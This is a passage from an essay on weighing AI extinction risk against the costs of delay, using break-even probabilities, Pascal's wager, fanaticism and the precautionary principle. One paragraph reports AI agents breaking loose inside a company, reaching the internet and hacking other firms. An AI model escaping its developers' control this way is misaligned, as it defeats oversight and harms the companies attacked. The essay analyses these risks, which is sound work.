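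Hendrycks and colleagues also give a reason to expect the danger to grow with the number of developers. If several research groups could each release a dangerous system, the least cautious group decides for everyone, and nobody can reverse its decision. If each of ten groups has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. By contrast, a safe system stays off the market only if all ten hold it back.

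Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a different argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods anything like today's. Their argument doesn't depend on going too fast being the worse mistake. At a 95% probability of danger, holding back has the smaller expected loss unless the loss from holding back needlessly is more than 19 times the loss from going too fast.

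Rebutting the two arguments therefore requires different evidence. Showing that delay would do far more harm than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose could defeat an argument that relies on a 1% danger, but it would hardly affect Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Showing that the danger is 10% rather than 95% would refute Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim but not the argument from permanence.

The two also justify different amounts of restraint. If present methods lead almost certainly to extinction, a pause can prevent it only if people learn to build AI differently in the meantime, so the pause has to be long. On the assumptions most favourable to acceleration, a thirty-year pause breaks even when the probability of extinction is about 23%, so it is easy to justify at 95% but would be a mistake at 5%.

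Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. This is strong evidence against the view that such systems would stay where their developers put them, but weaker evidence that extinction is nearly certain, because these agents were nowhere near able to kill everyone. They reply that people will get only one try with a system that can kill everyone, so surviving weaker ones proves little. But if weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones, so is their misbehaviour, and the case for a 95% chance of extinction has to come mainly from theory.

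### A catastrophe would cancel the benefits

Bengio imagines medical breakthroughs that double life expectancy but bring a risk that everyone dies or loses their freedom and democracy. He thinks such a bet "is not worth much" and would rather "find the cure for cancer a bit later". The reasoning is roughly:

1. People can enjoy what AI brings only if they survive.
2. A catastrophe would therefore destroy the benefits of AI along with everything else.
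3. No benefit would undo a catastrophe.
4. Therefore, avoiding catastrophe comes first.

Unless it accounts for how likely the harm is, this argument would also rule out driving to a restaurant. A fatal crash would prevent the dinner, and no dinner could make up for it, but people go anyway because they are very likely to arrive safely. Bengio asks for the pros and cons to be weighed, so he doesn't need the argument in this absolute form.

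It might still add something to the plain claim that a is large. Let life as it is now be worth 100, and suppose that a delay would prevent the catastrophe but lose a tenth of whatever AI adds. The two losses then depend on how much AI adds:

| What AI adds to a life worth 100 | a | b | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 145 | 5 | 3.3% |
| 900 | 910 | 90 | 9% |
| 9,900 | 9,010 | 990 | 9.9% |

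However large the benefits of AI, the break-even probability never reaches 10%, the share of those benefits that the delay would lose. Advocates of acceleration can't raise it to 10% by promising larger benefits, because extinction would take those away too. The argument's contribution is to correct the value of a, so anyone who has already counted the lost benefits in a would count them twice by treating the cancellation as a further reason for restraint.

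The limit disappears if the delay is permanent, because all the benefits are then lost, and larger promised benefits do strengthen the case for building AI. If AI would add 900 to a life worth 100, never building it is the larger expected loss unless the risk of catastrophe is above 90%. Bengio's conclusion therefore depends on the words "a bit later".

The second premise also fits some catastrophes better than others. Extinction would cancel the medical benefits of AI, but losing democracy would not, because a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power could still cure its subjects' cancers. And AI might prevent a different catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, which would be a reason to hurry even though it would not undo a disaster caused by AI.

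Bengio adds that many arguments for acceleration come from very rich people and from companies with a financial interest in speed, while the risk falls on everyone. This is a reason to check whose losses they have counted, but it isn't evidence about the size of the danger.

The idea that bad prospects deserve extra weight is older than the AI debate. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when technology puts humanity's existence at stake, people should give the prophecy of doom more weight than the prophecy of bliss. He thought that mistakes in evolution are survivable because its steps are small, whereas modern technology moves in huge steps. He also argued that people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil. Jonas accepted that individuals may gamble with their own lives, but not that anyone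 may stake humanity's existence on an improvement. He thought only the need to avert an equally great evil could excuse that gamble.

Jonas in effect sets the probability of danger to 1 whenever the possible outcome is doom. His rule gives a clear answer when only one choice could end in doom, but some people think that both speeding up AI and holding it back could. Someone who believes that humanity won't survive the next century without superintelligence could claim Jonas's exception to justify building it. To decide whether that person is right, we would need the probabilities that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

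### Underregulation is worse than overregulation

Grace applies the asymmetry to law. She has the impression that worldly people who think about AI policy are very concerned about overregulating it and about getting the rules exactly right. She thinks it is "way, way, way more important" to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping AI too much. Her argument has these steps:

1. If governments regulate dangerous AI too little, the result could be a catastrophe.
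2. If they regulate it too much, AI arrives later than it needed to.
3. If they choose the wrong rules, the usual result is also an unintended slowdown.
4. A slowdown does minuscule harm compared with a catastrophe.
5. Therefore, governments should worry far more about regulating too little.

This argument leaves out the chance that AI is dangerous, because the phrase "dangerous AI" already assumes it is. It also leaves out the chance that a particular rule would prevent the catastrophe, which varies greatly from rule to rule. The figures in the table below are all invented, with extinction counted as a loss of 10,000.

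| Rule | a | b | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release of the most capable systems, which prevent one catastrophe in ten | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| A ten-year worldwide halt, which prevents half of them | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| A licence for every shop that uses a chatbot, which prevents one in 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

Grace's claim is plausible for the tests and the halt, but someone could accept everything she writes about the stakes and still oppose the licences. Her claim covers rules that have a real chance of stopping a dangerous system. For those rules, it is a good answer to perfectionists, because even if clumsy drafting made the safety tests ten times as burdensome, their break-even probability would rise only to 4.8%.

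The third premise is weaker, because a badly chosen rule can add risk as well as delay. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that companies can take expensive precautions only if they have a lead over their rivals. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent of it.) Decker is writing about voluntary pauses, but a law that bound only the leading companies could have the same effect. The rule would then cause a loss even in the dangerous state, so no probability of danger would justify it. Similarly, prof serious worries about rules that obstruct the experiments needed to understand AI.

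Grace can reply that she wrote "very often", not "always", and that a rule covering every developer would remove most of Decker's problem. That seems right, but then the design of a rule matters more than her argument suggests, because regulating more is the safer mistake only when the extra regulation reduces the danger.

Others suspect that regulation would do harm beyond slowing AI down. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) quotes the technology newsletter Stratechery, whose author finds the idea of a national or global regulatory regime on intelligence so off-putting that they would "rather roll the dice". The author adds that survival isn't everything, because living freely matters a lot too. Reece is not sure about all the implications.

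This objection can change the answer. Suppose someone thinks life under such a regime would be half as bad as extinction. The regime would then lose 50 if AI is safe and save only 50 of the 100 at stake if AI is dangerous, so the break-even probability is 50%. Few people would consider safety tests or limits on the largest computing clusters nearly that bad, so the objection is much stronger against permanent worldwide surveillance than against most rules. Freedom is at stake on both sides, since Bengio counts its loss among the dangers of AI. Neither "roll the dice" nor "minuscule" specifies a probability.

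Grace also disagrees with colleagues who think of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that campaigners would be unwise to awaken. Her confidence fits the rest of her view, because if overregulation does little harm, a frightened public that demands too much regulation does little harm either. Someone who expects public anger to produce the licences for shops, or a law that binds only the safest companies, has more reason to hesitate before rousing the public.

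### A modest probability is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell published a much less demanding argument in January 2026. It doesn't require anyone to believe that catastrophe is likely:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, because nothing in principle prevents it and there is no reason to expect politics to prevent it automatically.
2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
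3. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it.
4. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is a credible near-term risk of disempowerment or extinction.
5. People should not neglect such risks, which call for urgent investigation and investment in precautions.
6. Therefore, the risk from AI calls for urgent investigation and investment in precautions.

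The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives within the five years. The chance of catastrophe also depends on how likely catastrophe is if superintelligence arrives, which "nobody can be confident" leaves open. If that likelihood is 10%, the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence within the five years is 0.1%. Some critics call arguments from probabilities this small Pascal's wagers, although engineers and insurers routinely deal with risks of one in a thousand.

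One reader objected that even 1% is far too high. The reader argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade starts well below 1%, and that recent progress doesn't raise it because language models lack the essential ability to notice what they can't do and learn it efficiently. The reader cited Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, a century before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer.

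Chappell answered that a decade of surprising progress, in which many experts take superintelligence seriously, is more likely than an ordinary decade to produce it. Lovelace could have been 99% confident of a hurdle and still consistently given rapid success a 1% chance. Another participant started from a 25% chance over the next hundred years, spread it evenly to get 2.5% a decade, and divided that by five to be cautious. The resulting 0.5% still seemed worth worrying about.

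The claim that recent progress is no evidence at all has also become harder to defend. By September 2026, Yudkowsky and colleagues could cite AI agents that automated hours-long software tasks and an Anthropic model, Mythos, with the hacking ability of a nation state. Decker denies that there is any realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, but someone could agree with that and still accept a 1% chance within a decade.

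Another critic objected that nobody can test such a forecast. If the decade passes without incident, someone who said 2% and someone who said 0.002% can both think they were right. This is a fair reason to distrust precise figures, but it applies equally to the confident low figure, and Chappell needs only a lower limit on the probability.

The reader who thought 1% too high also rejected the conclusion, on the grounds that companies, universities and governments already take the risk seriously and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist yet. The same reader thought a ban on AI research would be harmful and could never end, since nobody would be able to do the research that might show it was safe to lift. But Chappell asked for investigation and precautions, not a ban, and the difference matters a great deal at low probabilities. With extinction as a loss of 1,000,000,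 and with invented figures for the rest, the total losses might be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Better than doing nothing if danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000,000 | 0 | |
| Fund safety research, which prevents one catastrophe in 100 | 990,001 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Halt development, which prevents one in two | 510,000 | 10,000 | 2% |

At a 0.1% chance of danger, the expected loss is 1,000 from doing nothing, about 991 from funding research and 10,500 from a halt. At 5%, the halt has the lowest expected loss of the three, at 35,000 compared with about 49,500 for research. Research is better than doing nothing even at very low probabilities because it costs so little, though it prevents far fewer catastrophes than a halt would.

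(Part of the cost of a halt does shrink when superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, because a halt can't delay cures that nobody was about to discover. But it would still hold back less capable AI, and governments would still have to enforce it.)

Knight Lee's open letter, *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, uses the same reasoning. It compares the American military budget, about $800 billion, with the roughly $0.1 billion spent on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Lee argues that a government which spends 8,000 times less on alignment must believe that the risk is 8,000 times smaller. If the military risk is equivalent to an 8% chance that one person in ten dies by 2100, the AI risk would be equivalent to a 0.001% chance of the same outcome.

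In the surveys Lee cites, the median forecaster with an excellent record put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale at 2.1%, and the median AI expert put it at between 5% and 12%. Someone who sees even a 0.05% chance that further study would lead them to a 2% estimate must already accept a risk of 0.001%. The budget figures date from about 2024, but even if the gap were ten times smaller, the implied risk would be only 0.01%.

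Several commenters pointed out that budgets should follow what the next dollar achieves, not the size of the risk. One wrote that military planners know what to buy, while nobody knows how to buy AI safety. Lee answered that a country whose enemies had built unstoppable swarms of drones would not cut its defence budget just because its experts disagreed about how to fight them. Lee added that if there is an even chance that spending on AI safety works as well as other spending on risk, it is at least half as effective on average. The commenters are right that the ratio of 8,000 proves nothing by itself. But Lee's reply is sufficient, because the research would be worthwhile at probabilities well below 1% even if its value were halved or divided by ten.

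Another commenter feared that money for safety would end up speeding up AI. By Lee's figures, an extra $1 billion for each would multiply spending on alignment at least sixfold and raise spending on AI capabilities by at most half a percent. This is reassuring if the money goes to alignment, but less so if companies use the results to build more capable products. Lee concludes that a quantitative case is far easier to make for funding than for regulation. Politicians who reject a pause because they think the danger is small, or because they expect China to race ahead, would find it much harder to insist that they are 99.999% sure of safety.

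An argument for a halt needs more than Chappell's premises, especially if only one company or country is to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's view that stopping alone would be justified only if some combination of the following were true: making AI safe is close to hopeless, at least while companies race; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations from AI companies help bring about a wider pause. A 1% chance that superintelligence arrives soon supports none of these claims.

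Mowshowitz answers that the list leaves out other possible reasons, so stopping could be right even if all four claims were false. A halt can also be narrower than the one in the table. Irving's proposed conditional pause could cover only a company's largest training runs, or also its smaller capabilities experiments, and the company could define it to suit its own teams. That would reduce the losses from halting and lower its break-even probability, and any staff who moved to safety work would add to that research during the pause.

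Mowshowitz also thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Some people treat this as a moral duty that no calculation of expected loss can override. But they still have to decide how likely that outcome must be before the duty applies.

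## Pascal's wager, rival wagers and very small probabilities

If both losses are finite, the break-even probability is above zero. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal described a choice with an infinite payoff, which reduces the break-even probability to zero. Critics of AI safety often compare the case for restraint to Pascal's wager. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the wager assumes.

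### An infinite payoff

Pascal argued that people should believe in God, or at least try to, because belief is the better bet. He was not trying to prove that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out the choice as a table of gains:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

The three values marked f can be any finite numbers. Let p be the probability that God exists. Then:

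- expected value of wagering for God = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f1 = ∞
- expected value of wagering against God = p × f2 + (1 − p) × f3, which is finite

The conclusion of Pascal's wager is the same whether the probability that God exists is a half or a billionth, because an infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Only someone who puts the probability at exactly zero can ignore the wager.

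If loss a in the AI table were infinite, holding back would likewise be better however unlikely the danger. But the same reasoning would forbid far too much. Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, recalls that in 2008 the German chemist Otto Rössler went to court to stop physicists from switching on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because it might create a miniature black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none of them called it impossible. If losing the Earth were an infinite loss, even that small chance would have been reason enough never to switch the machine on.

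### Many gods and two catastrophes

The best-known objection to the wager is that Pascal considered only one god. As the philosopher Denis Diderot put it, an imam could reason just as well this way. Stated exactly, the objection runs:

1. One act has some positive chance of an infinite payoff, so its expected value is infinite.
2. A rival act also has some positive chance of an infinite payoff, so its expected value is infinite too.
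3. Therefore neither act has the greater expected value, even if the first chance is 90% and the second is one in a billion.

The size of the payoff favoured belief in Pascal's God only because his table contained no other way to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a machine that gives everyone infinite pleasure, whatever they believe, and a perverse god who punishes the people who wager for him. With the perverse god in the table, the expected value of belief includes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Even going out for a hamburger has infinite expected value, because a person who does that has some chance of ending up a believer anyway.

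The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed that when several acts have infinite expected value, we break the tie by choosing the act most likely to bring the infinite payoff. This ranks the acts, but only by comparing their probabilities, which the infinite payoff was supposed to make irrelevant.

Leben applies Pascal's wager to AI. He accepts that AI destroying humanity would be an infinite loss, and that this is likely enough to take seriously. But he adds a second catastrophe, in which humanity dies out because it never built the AI it needed to survive some other threat. He concludes that the two infinite losses "cancel each other out". In his view, that leaves only ordinary benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, so people should build AI.

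The cancelling step fails because infinity minus infinity is undefined. It also fails with finite losses, unless the two catastrophes are equally likely. Suppose extinction is a loss of 10,000 and never building AI also loses 100 in missed benefits.

| Chance of extinction if people build AI | Chance of extinction if they never do | Expected loss of building | Expected loss of never building |
|---|---|---|---|
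| 5% | 5% | 500 | 600 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 500 | 550 |
| 5% | 3% | 500 | 400 |
| 1% | 20% | 100 | 2,100 |

With these numbers, the ordinary benefits change the answer only when building is the riskier act by less than one percentage point. Otherwise, the answer depends on which act is riskier. Leben's test of whether each catastrophe is "plausible" can't show this, because a 1% risk and a 20% risk could both pass it.

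Leben notes that both sides can make the same argument and concludes that the two cancel. Another common reaction is that neither argument proves anything. That is true of arguments that mention only the size of the losses, but it doesn't make the two choices equally good. Someone who smells smoke in an office might burn to death by staying or be hit by a bus after going outside. The two deaths are about equally bad, but the person should still leave because the smoke makes fire the more likely danger.

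When the stakes are finite, anyone who wants the smaller expected loss therefore has to multiply each loss by its probability and compare the results, which would be equal only by coincidence. A rival argument gives people a second probability to estimate, but no reason to think it equals the first.

### Pascal's mugging

Finite stakes can still cause problems if they are large enough. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky invented a thought experiment in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays. Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue with Pascal as the victim.

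Bostrom's mugger has no weapon, so he offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will use magic to give him extra days of happy life. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes the figures, in which Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion and values the money in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic, which gives an expected gain of 1,000 quadrillion divided by 10 quadrillion, or 100 happy days, in exchange for one.

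Pascal could say that he trusts the mugger even less than that, but the mugger can then promise more. To resist every such offer, Pascal would have to believe that each tenfold increase in the promise makes it at least ten times less credible, without limit. He could also adapt the many-gods objection and argue that some other stranger might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. This works if the two chances are exactly equal. But if handing over the wallet is more likely to bring the reward, by even 1 in 10 quadrillion, the expected gain is 100 days again.

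### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Every alternative to expected value has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and keeps offering swaps that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for a number of years written as 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is less than one in a billion trillion, and the person dies that night.

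Every swap looks like a good one, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** it recommends giving up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a good that is large enough.
- **Timidity:** it sometimes permits refusing an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
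- **Intransitivity:** it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

On an intransitive theory, each of the devil's swaps could be an improvement even though the first ticket is better than the last. Someone who followed the theory could swap all the way to the last ticket, pay to get the first one back, and start again. Beckstead and Thomas say little about this option, and most of the debate is about the other two.

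The table shows where three rules would stop. The second rule ignores any chance below one in a million. The third gives x extra years a utility of x/(x + 100), so 100 extra years are worth half as much as the best possible life, and no number of years is worth more than 1. The one-in-a-million threshold and the constant of 100 are only illustrations.

| Rule | Swaps accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
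|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected years | 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in a billion trillion |
| Ignore chances below one in a million | 13,808 | 1 followed by 13,808 zeros | about 1 in a million |
| Maximise expected utility, with utility limited to 1 | 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% |

The first rule is reckless, because each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts this kind of result. He defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite value, there is some larger finite value such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the smaller value for certain. His example is a choice between a malaria charity that is sure to save one life and research that has a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the far future.

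Wilkinson admits that he finds fanaticism counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a one-in-100 chance of being a false positive as on one with a one-in-a-million chance. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications. People who reject it must turn down trades as attractive as the devil's and let their choices depend on events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

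If the total value of the world has an upper limit, the value of saving a life today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on how many good lives the ancient Egyptians led. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection, arguing that good events long ago in remote galaxies could hardly make it trivial to help the hundreds of millions of people now in extreme poverty.

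In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 and called it Nicolausian discounting. It solves the mugger case, since 1 in 10 quadrillion is far below any threshold a person would be likely to choose. It helps much less with the devil's swaps. With a threshold of one in a million, the person still accepts 13,808 swaps and ends up with a ticket that will almost certainly fail, then refuses the next swap even though it is no better or worse than the others. Stopping while the ticket still had an even chance of working would require a threshold of about 50%, which is too high for anyone to live by.

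The rule also depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. In a raffle with two million tickets and a different prize for each, every outcome has a chance of one in two million. Ignoring all of them would make a free ticket worthless, even though it is certain to win something. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that defenders of the view need a way to tell harmless cases like this from troublesome ones, and that the available ways have their own problems. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a tidier rule, though it is still timid. It sets aside the very best and worst results of each gamble, up to some total probability, and uses them only to break ties.

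The example of seatbelts also seems to count against ignoring small chances. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in a hundred million and still thinks a seatbelt is worth wearing. At that rate, someone who makes 50,000 journeys in a lifetime has about a one in 2,000 chance of a serious crash. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* therefore treats wearing a seatbelt as a commitment that reduces this lifetime risk. Seen that way, the example doesn't support making large sacrifices for a single long shot.

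A limit on utility gives the most sensible answer to the devil's offer. Someone whose utility has a limit stops after five swaps, because 100,000 years already have 99.9% of the greatest possible utility and more years can't make up for even a small extra risk. But they would refuse the sixth swap even if the devil offered a trillion times as many years instead of ten times. A limit is also less plausible for bad outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas see no reason why another year of misery should matter less because many others came before it.

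In the case of AI, a limit on how bad an outcome can be also limits a, the ratio of the loss from extinction to the loss from a needless delay. If extinction can be at most 10,000 times as bad as the delay, the break-even probability of danger can't fall below about 0.01%, however many future generations an advocate of restraint includes in the loss. The same limit would stop an advocate of acceleration from justifying every risk, however large, by promising ever more happy people.

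Philosophers haven't settled this dispute. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares decision theory with classical mechanics, which works well for moderately sized objects at moderate speeds but fails at the extremes. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) argues that a rational person may take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, and rules out only the most sweeping versions of fanaticism and of its opposite. If either is right, someone can reject the mugger's offer and still use expected loss for everyday risks.

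### Whether the arguments about AI are of this kind

People who worry about AI usually reply that the probabilities in dispute are not tiny. Irving's estimate and the survey medians that Lee cites range from about 2% to 50%, and even Chappell's deliberately modest argument gave about one in a thousand. Speyer calls it a straw man to say that AI safety relies on Pascalian reasoning, and writes that no major advocate has ever said the chance of advanced AI doesn't matter.

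This is a good reply to anyone who calls every risk below 50% "Pascalian". Under all three rules in the table, a 1% chance counts. People can still dispute whether the true figure is 1% or one in a billion, but that is a dispute about AI, which the puzzles about muggers don't help settle.

Some advocates of restraint count trillions of trillions of future people who will never live if humanity dies out soon. A more careful critic can say that the tiny probability is the chance that so many people would ever exist, which gets smaller if humanity is likely to destroy itself soon anyway. A 10% risk of extinction doesn't answer this objection. But much of the case for restraint doesn't depend on those people. A calculation that counted only people alive today, on assumptions that favoured acceleration, gave a break-even probability of 0.76% for a one-year delay.

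Speyer mainly argues that the charge can apply to pessimists. If humanity's chance of surviving AI is as tiny as some of them believe, asking people to make sacrifices for the bright future that might follow is a bet on a tiny probability of an enormous good. Speyer doubts that the odds are so low, because so much about the future is unknown. The charge applies equally to anyone who concedes that disaster is nearly certain but would still speed up AI for a small chance of a paradise lasting billions of years.

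### A risk and a change in a risk

The benefit of an act depends on how much it changes the risk. A 10% risk is an ordinary probability, but one person's work may change it by far less than a thousandth of a percentage point. If the risk of extinction is 10% and a policy would prevent one catastrophe in ten, the policy lowers the risk by one percentage point, to 9%. If a researcher's whole career would prevent one catastrophe in ten million, it lowers the same risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million.

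In 2013 Bostrom made a famous claim about a change of exactly that size: reducing existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" has at least a hundred times the expected value of a million human lives. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, who relies on published research instead of magic, supplies a number of future people that gives this result. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and holds a billion people on average, and each lives for 100 years, then ten quadrillion people could still be born. One chance in a hundred million of saving them all is worth 100 million lives in expectation, which is a hundred times a million.

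The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought that politicians might take Bostrom's claim literally as a guide to policy. He repeats the sentence in *Full speed ahead!*, this time about Bostrom's recent paper on when to build superintelligence, and thinks it fits that paper even better.

His unease is reasonable. Taken literally, and with expected lives as the only consideration, the claim would justify a policy that killed 99 million people to lower existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure a change that small, so supporters of almost any policy could say theirs achieves it. One government could cite the claim to justify shutting down every AI laboratory, and another could cite it to justify building superintelligence as fast as possible because superintelligence might prevent a pandemic.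 Someone can accept Bostrom's claim about the value of reducing risk and still doubt that anybody knows which policies reduce it.

The multiplication may also be impossible. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the value of humanity's future may have no defined expectation in the ordinary theory, so there would be no expected value to multiply by one in a hundred million. He thinks a suitable extension of the theory could solve the problem.

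A tiny reduction in risk can be worth making even if we count only people alive now. One chance in a hundred million of saving all 8.2 billion of them is worth 82 lives in expectation. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can save a life from malaria for $2,000, so saving 82 would cost $164,000. A career that lowered the risk by this much would compare well with many others, and the case for it would not rely on the reasoning in Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's entry likewise compares this kind of work with voting, where one ballot very rarely decides the result but few people would call a request to vote a mugging.

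The comparison with voting is weaker in one respect, because a safety researcher has no comparable way to judge the size or direction of their effect. A voter can estimate the chance of casting the deciding ballot from polls and past results, and knows which candidate the ballot will help. If the researcher's career instead lowers the risk by one chance in a hundred billion, it saves less than a tenth of a life in expectation, and if the research helps companies build more dangerous systems sooner, it does harm. This uncertainty is a more serious objection to such work than the small size of the effect.

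A rule of ignoring tiny changes in probability would be unsafe. Suppose ten million people could each lower a 10% risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. Together they could eliminate the risk, but if each of them ignores changes that small, nobody acts and the risk stays at 10%.

Governments face the problem of very small probabilities much less often than individuals do. A treaty that halved a 10% risk of catastrophe would lower it by five percentage points. Even a law that cut the same risk by only one hundredth would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in a thousand. A legislator who rejects such a law as a Pascalian gamble is treating its effect as if it were as small as that of one person's career.

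## The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

For decades, governments have written asymmetric-loss arguments into treaties, usually as the precautionary principle. The principle has more than 20 definitions, which differ mainly on what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Supporters of new technology have responded with an innovation principle, which also has weak and strong forms.

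### What each principle requires

The weak form of the precautionary principle comes from the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), adopted at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under the declaration, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not put off cost-effective precautions merely because scientists are not yet sure of the danger. A government can follow this rule and still decline to act if the precautions are not cost-effective.

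The strong form dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which helped to convene them, included their statement in its account, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They wanted precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and they wanted the activity's proponent, not the public, to bear the burden of proof. They did not limit the rule to serious harms or mention cost.

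A third form of the principle requires proof of safety. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), quotes the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities "should not proceed" when people do not fully understand their possible harms. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the head of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, described the principle as a mandate to prevent such activities until scientists have shown that the damage will not occur. This sets the break-even probability of danger at zero, which is a stricter standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal courts.

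A group of European companies began to promote the innovation principle in 2013. They asked European Union institutions to assess and address the effect of every proposed rule on innovation. On a modest reading, regulators would only have to count b, the loss from wrongly holding back. "Permissionless innovation", a phrase popularised by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, goes much further. It lets people try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm.

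| Rule | What happens when the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|
| Weak precautionary principle | Regulators may restrict the activity if the restriction is worth its cost |
| Strong precautionary principle | Regulators restrict the activity until its proponent shows that it is safe enough |
| Proof of safety | Regulators forbid the activity until no doubt remains |
| Weak innovation principle | Regulators may allow the activity, having counted what a restriction would lose |
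| Permissionless innovation | The activity goes ahead until a critic shows that it is seriously harmful |

A regulator can follow both weak rules at once, because together they amount to counting both losses. The strong precautionary principle and permissionless innovation contradict each other whenever the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for advanced AI.

### Precautions carry risks too

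Sunstein's objection to the strong form is that it "leads in no direction at all". The argument is short:

1. The strong form restricts any step that threatens health or the environment until someone has shown the step to be safe.
2. Every option carries some such threat, including regulation and doing nothing.
3. Therefore, the strong form restricts every option.

One of Sunstein's examples, in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the level the law then allowed might have killed more than 100 people a year. But a stricter limit makes piped water more expensive, and households that switch to private wells may drink more arsenic.

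The objection fits AI well because holding AI back threatens health if it delays cures. Under the strong form, advocates of a pause would therefore have to show that the pause is safe. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only one risk. They also mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, so they overlook a patient whom AI would have cured more easily than one whom AI has harmed. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, applied the objection to AI and concluded that the principle offers little more than the advice "better safe than sorry".

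The law professor Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form neither requires eliminating all risk nor ignores trade-offs. Its purpose is to make companies study the risks of their products before anyone is harmed. That is a good reason to make companies gather evidence, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, or whether people who propose a burdensome precaution must gather evidence too.

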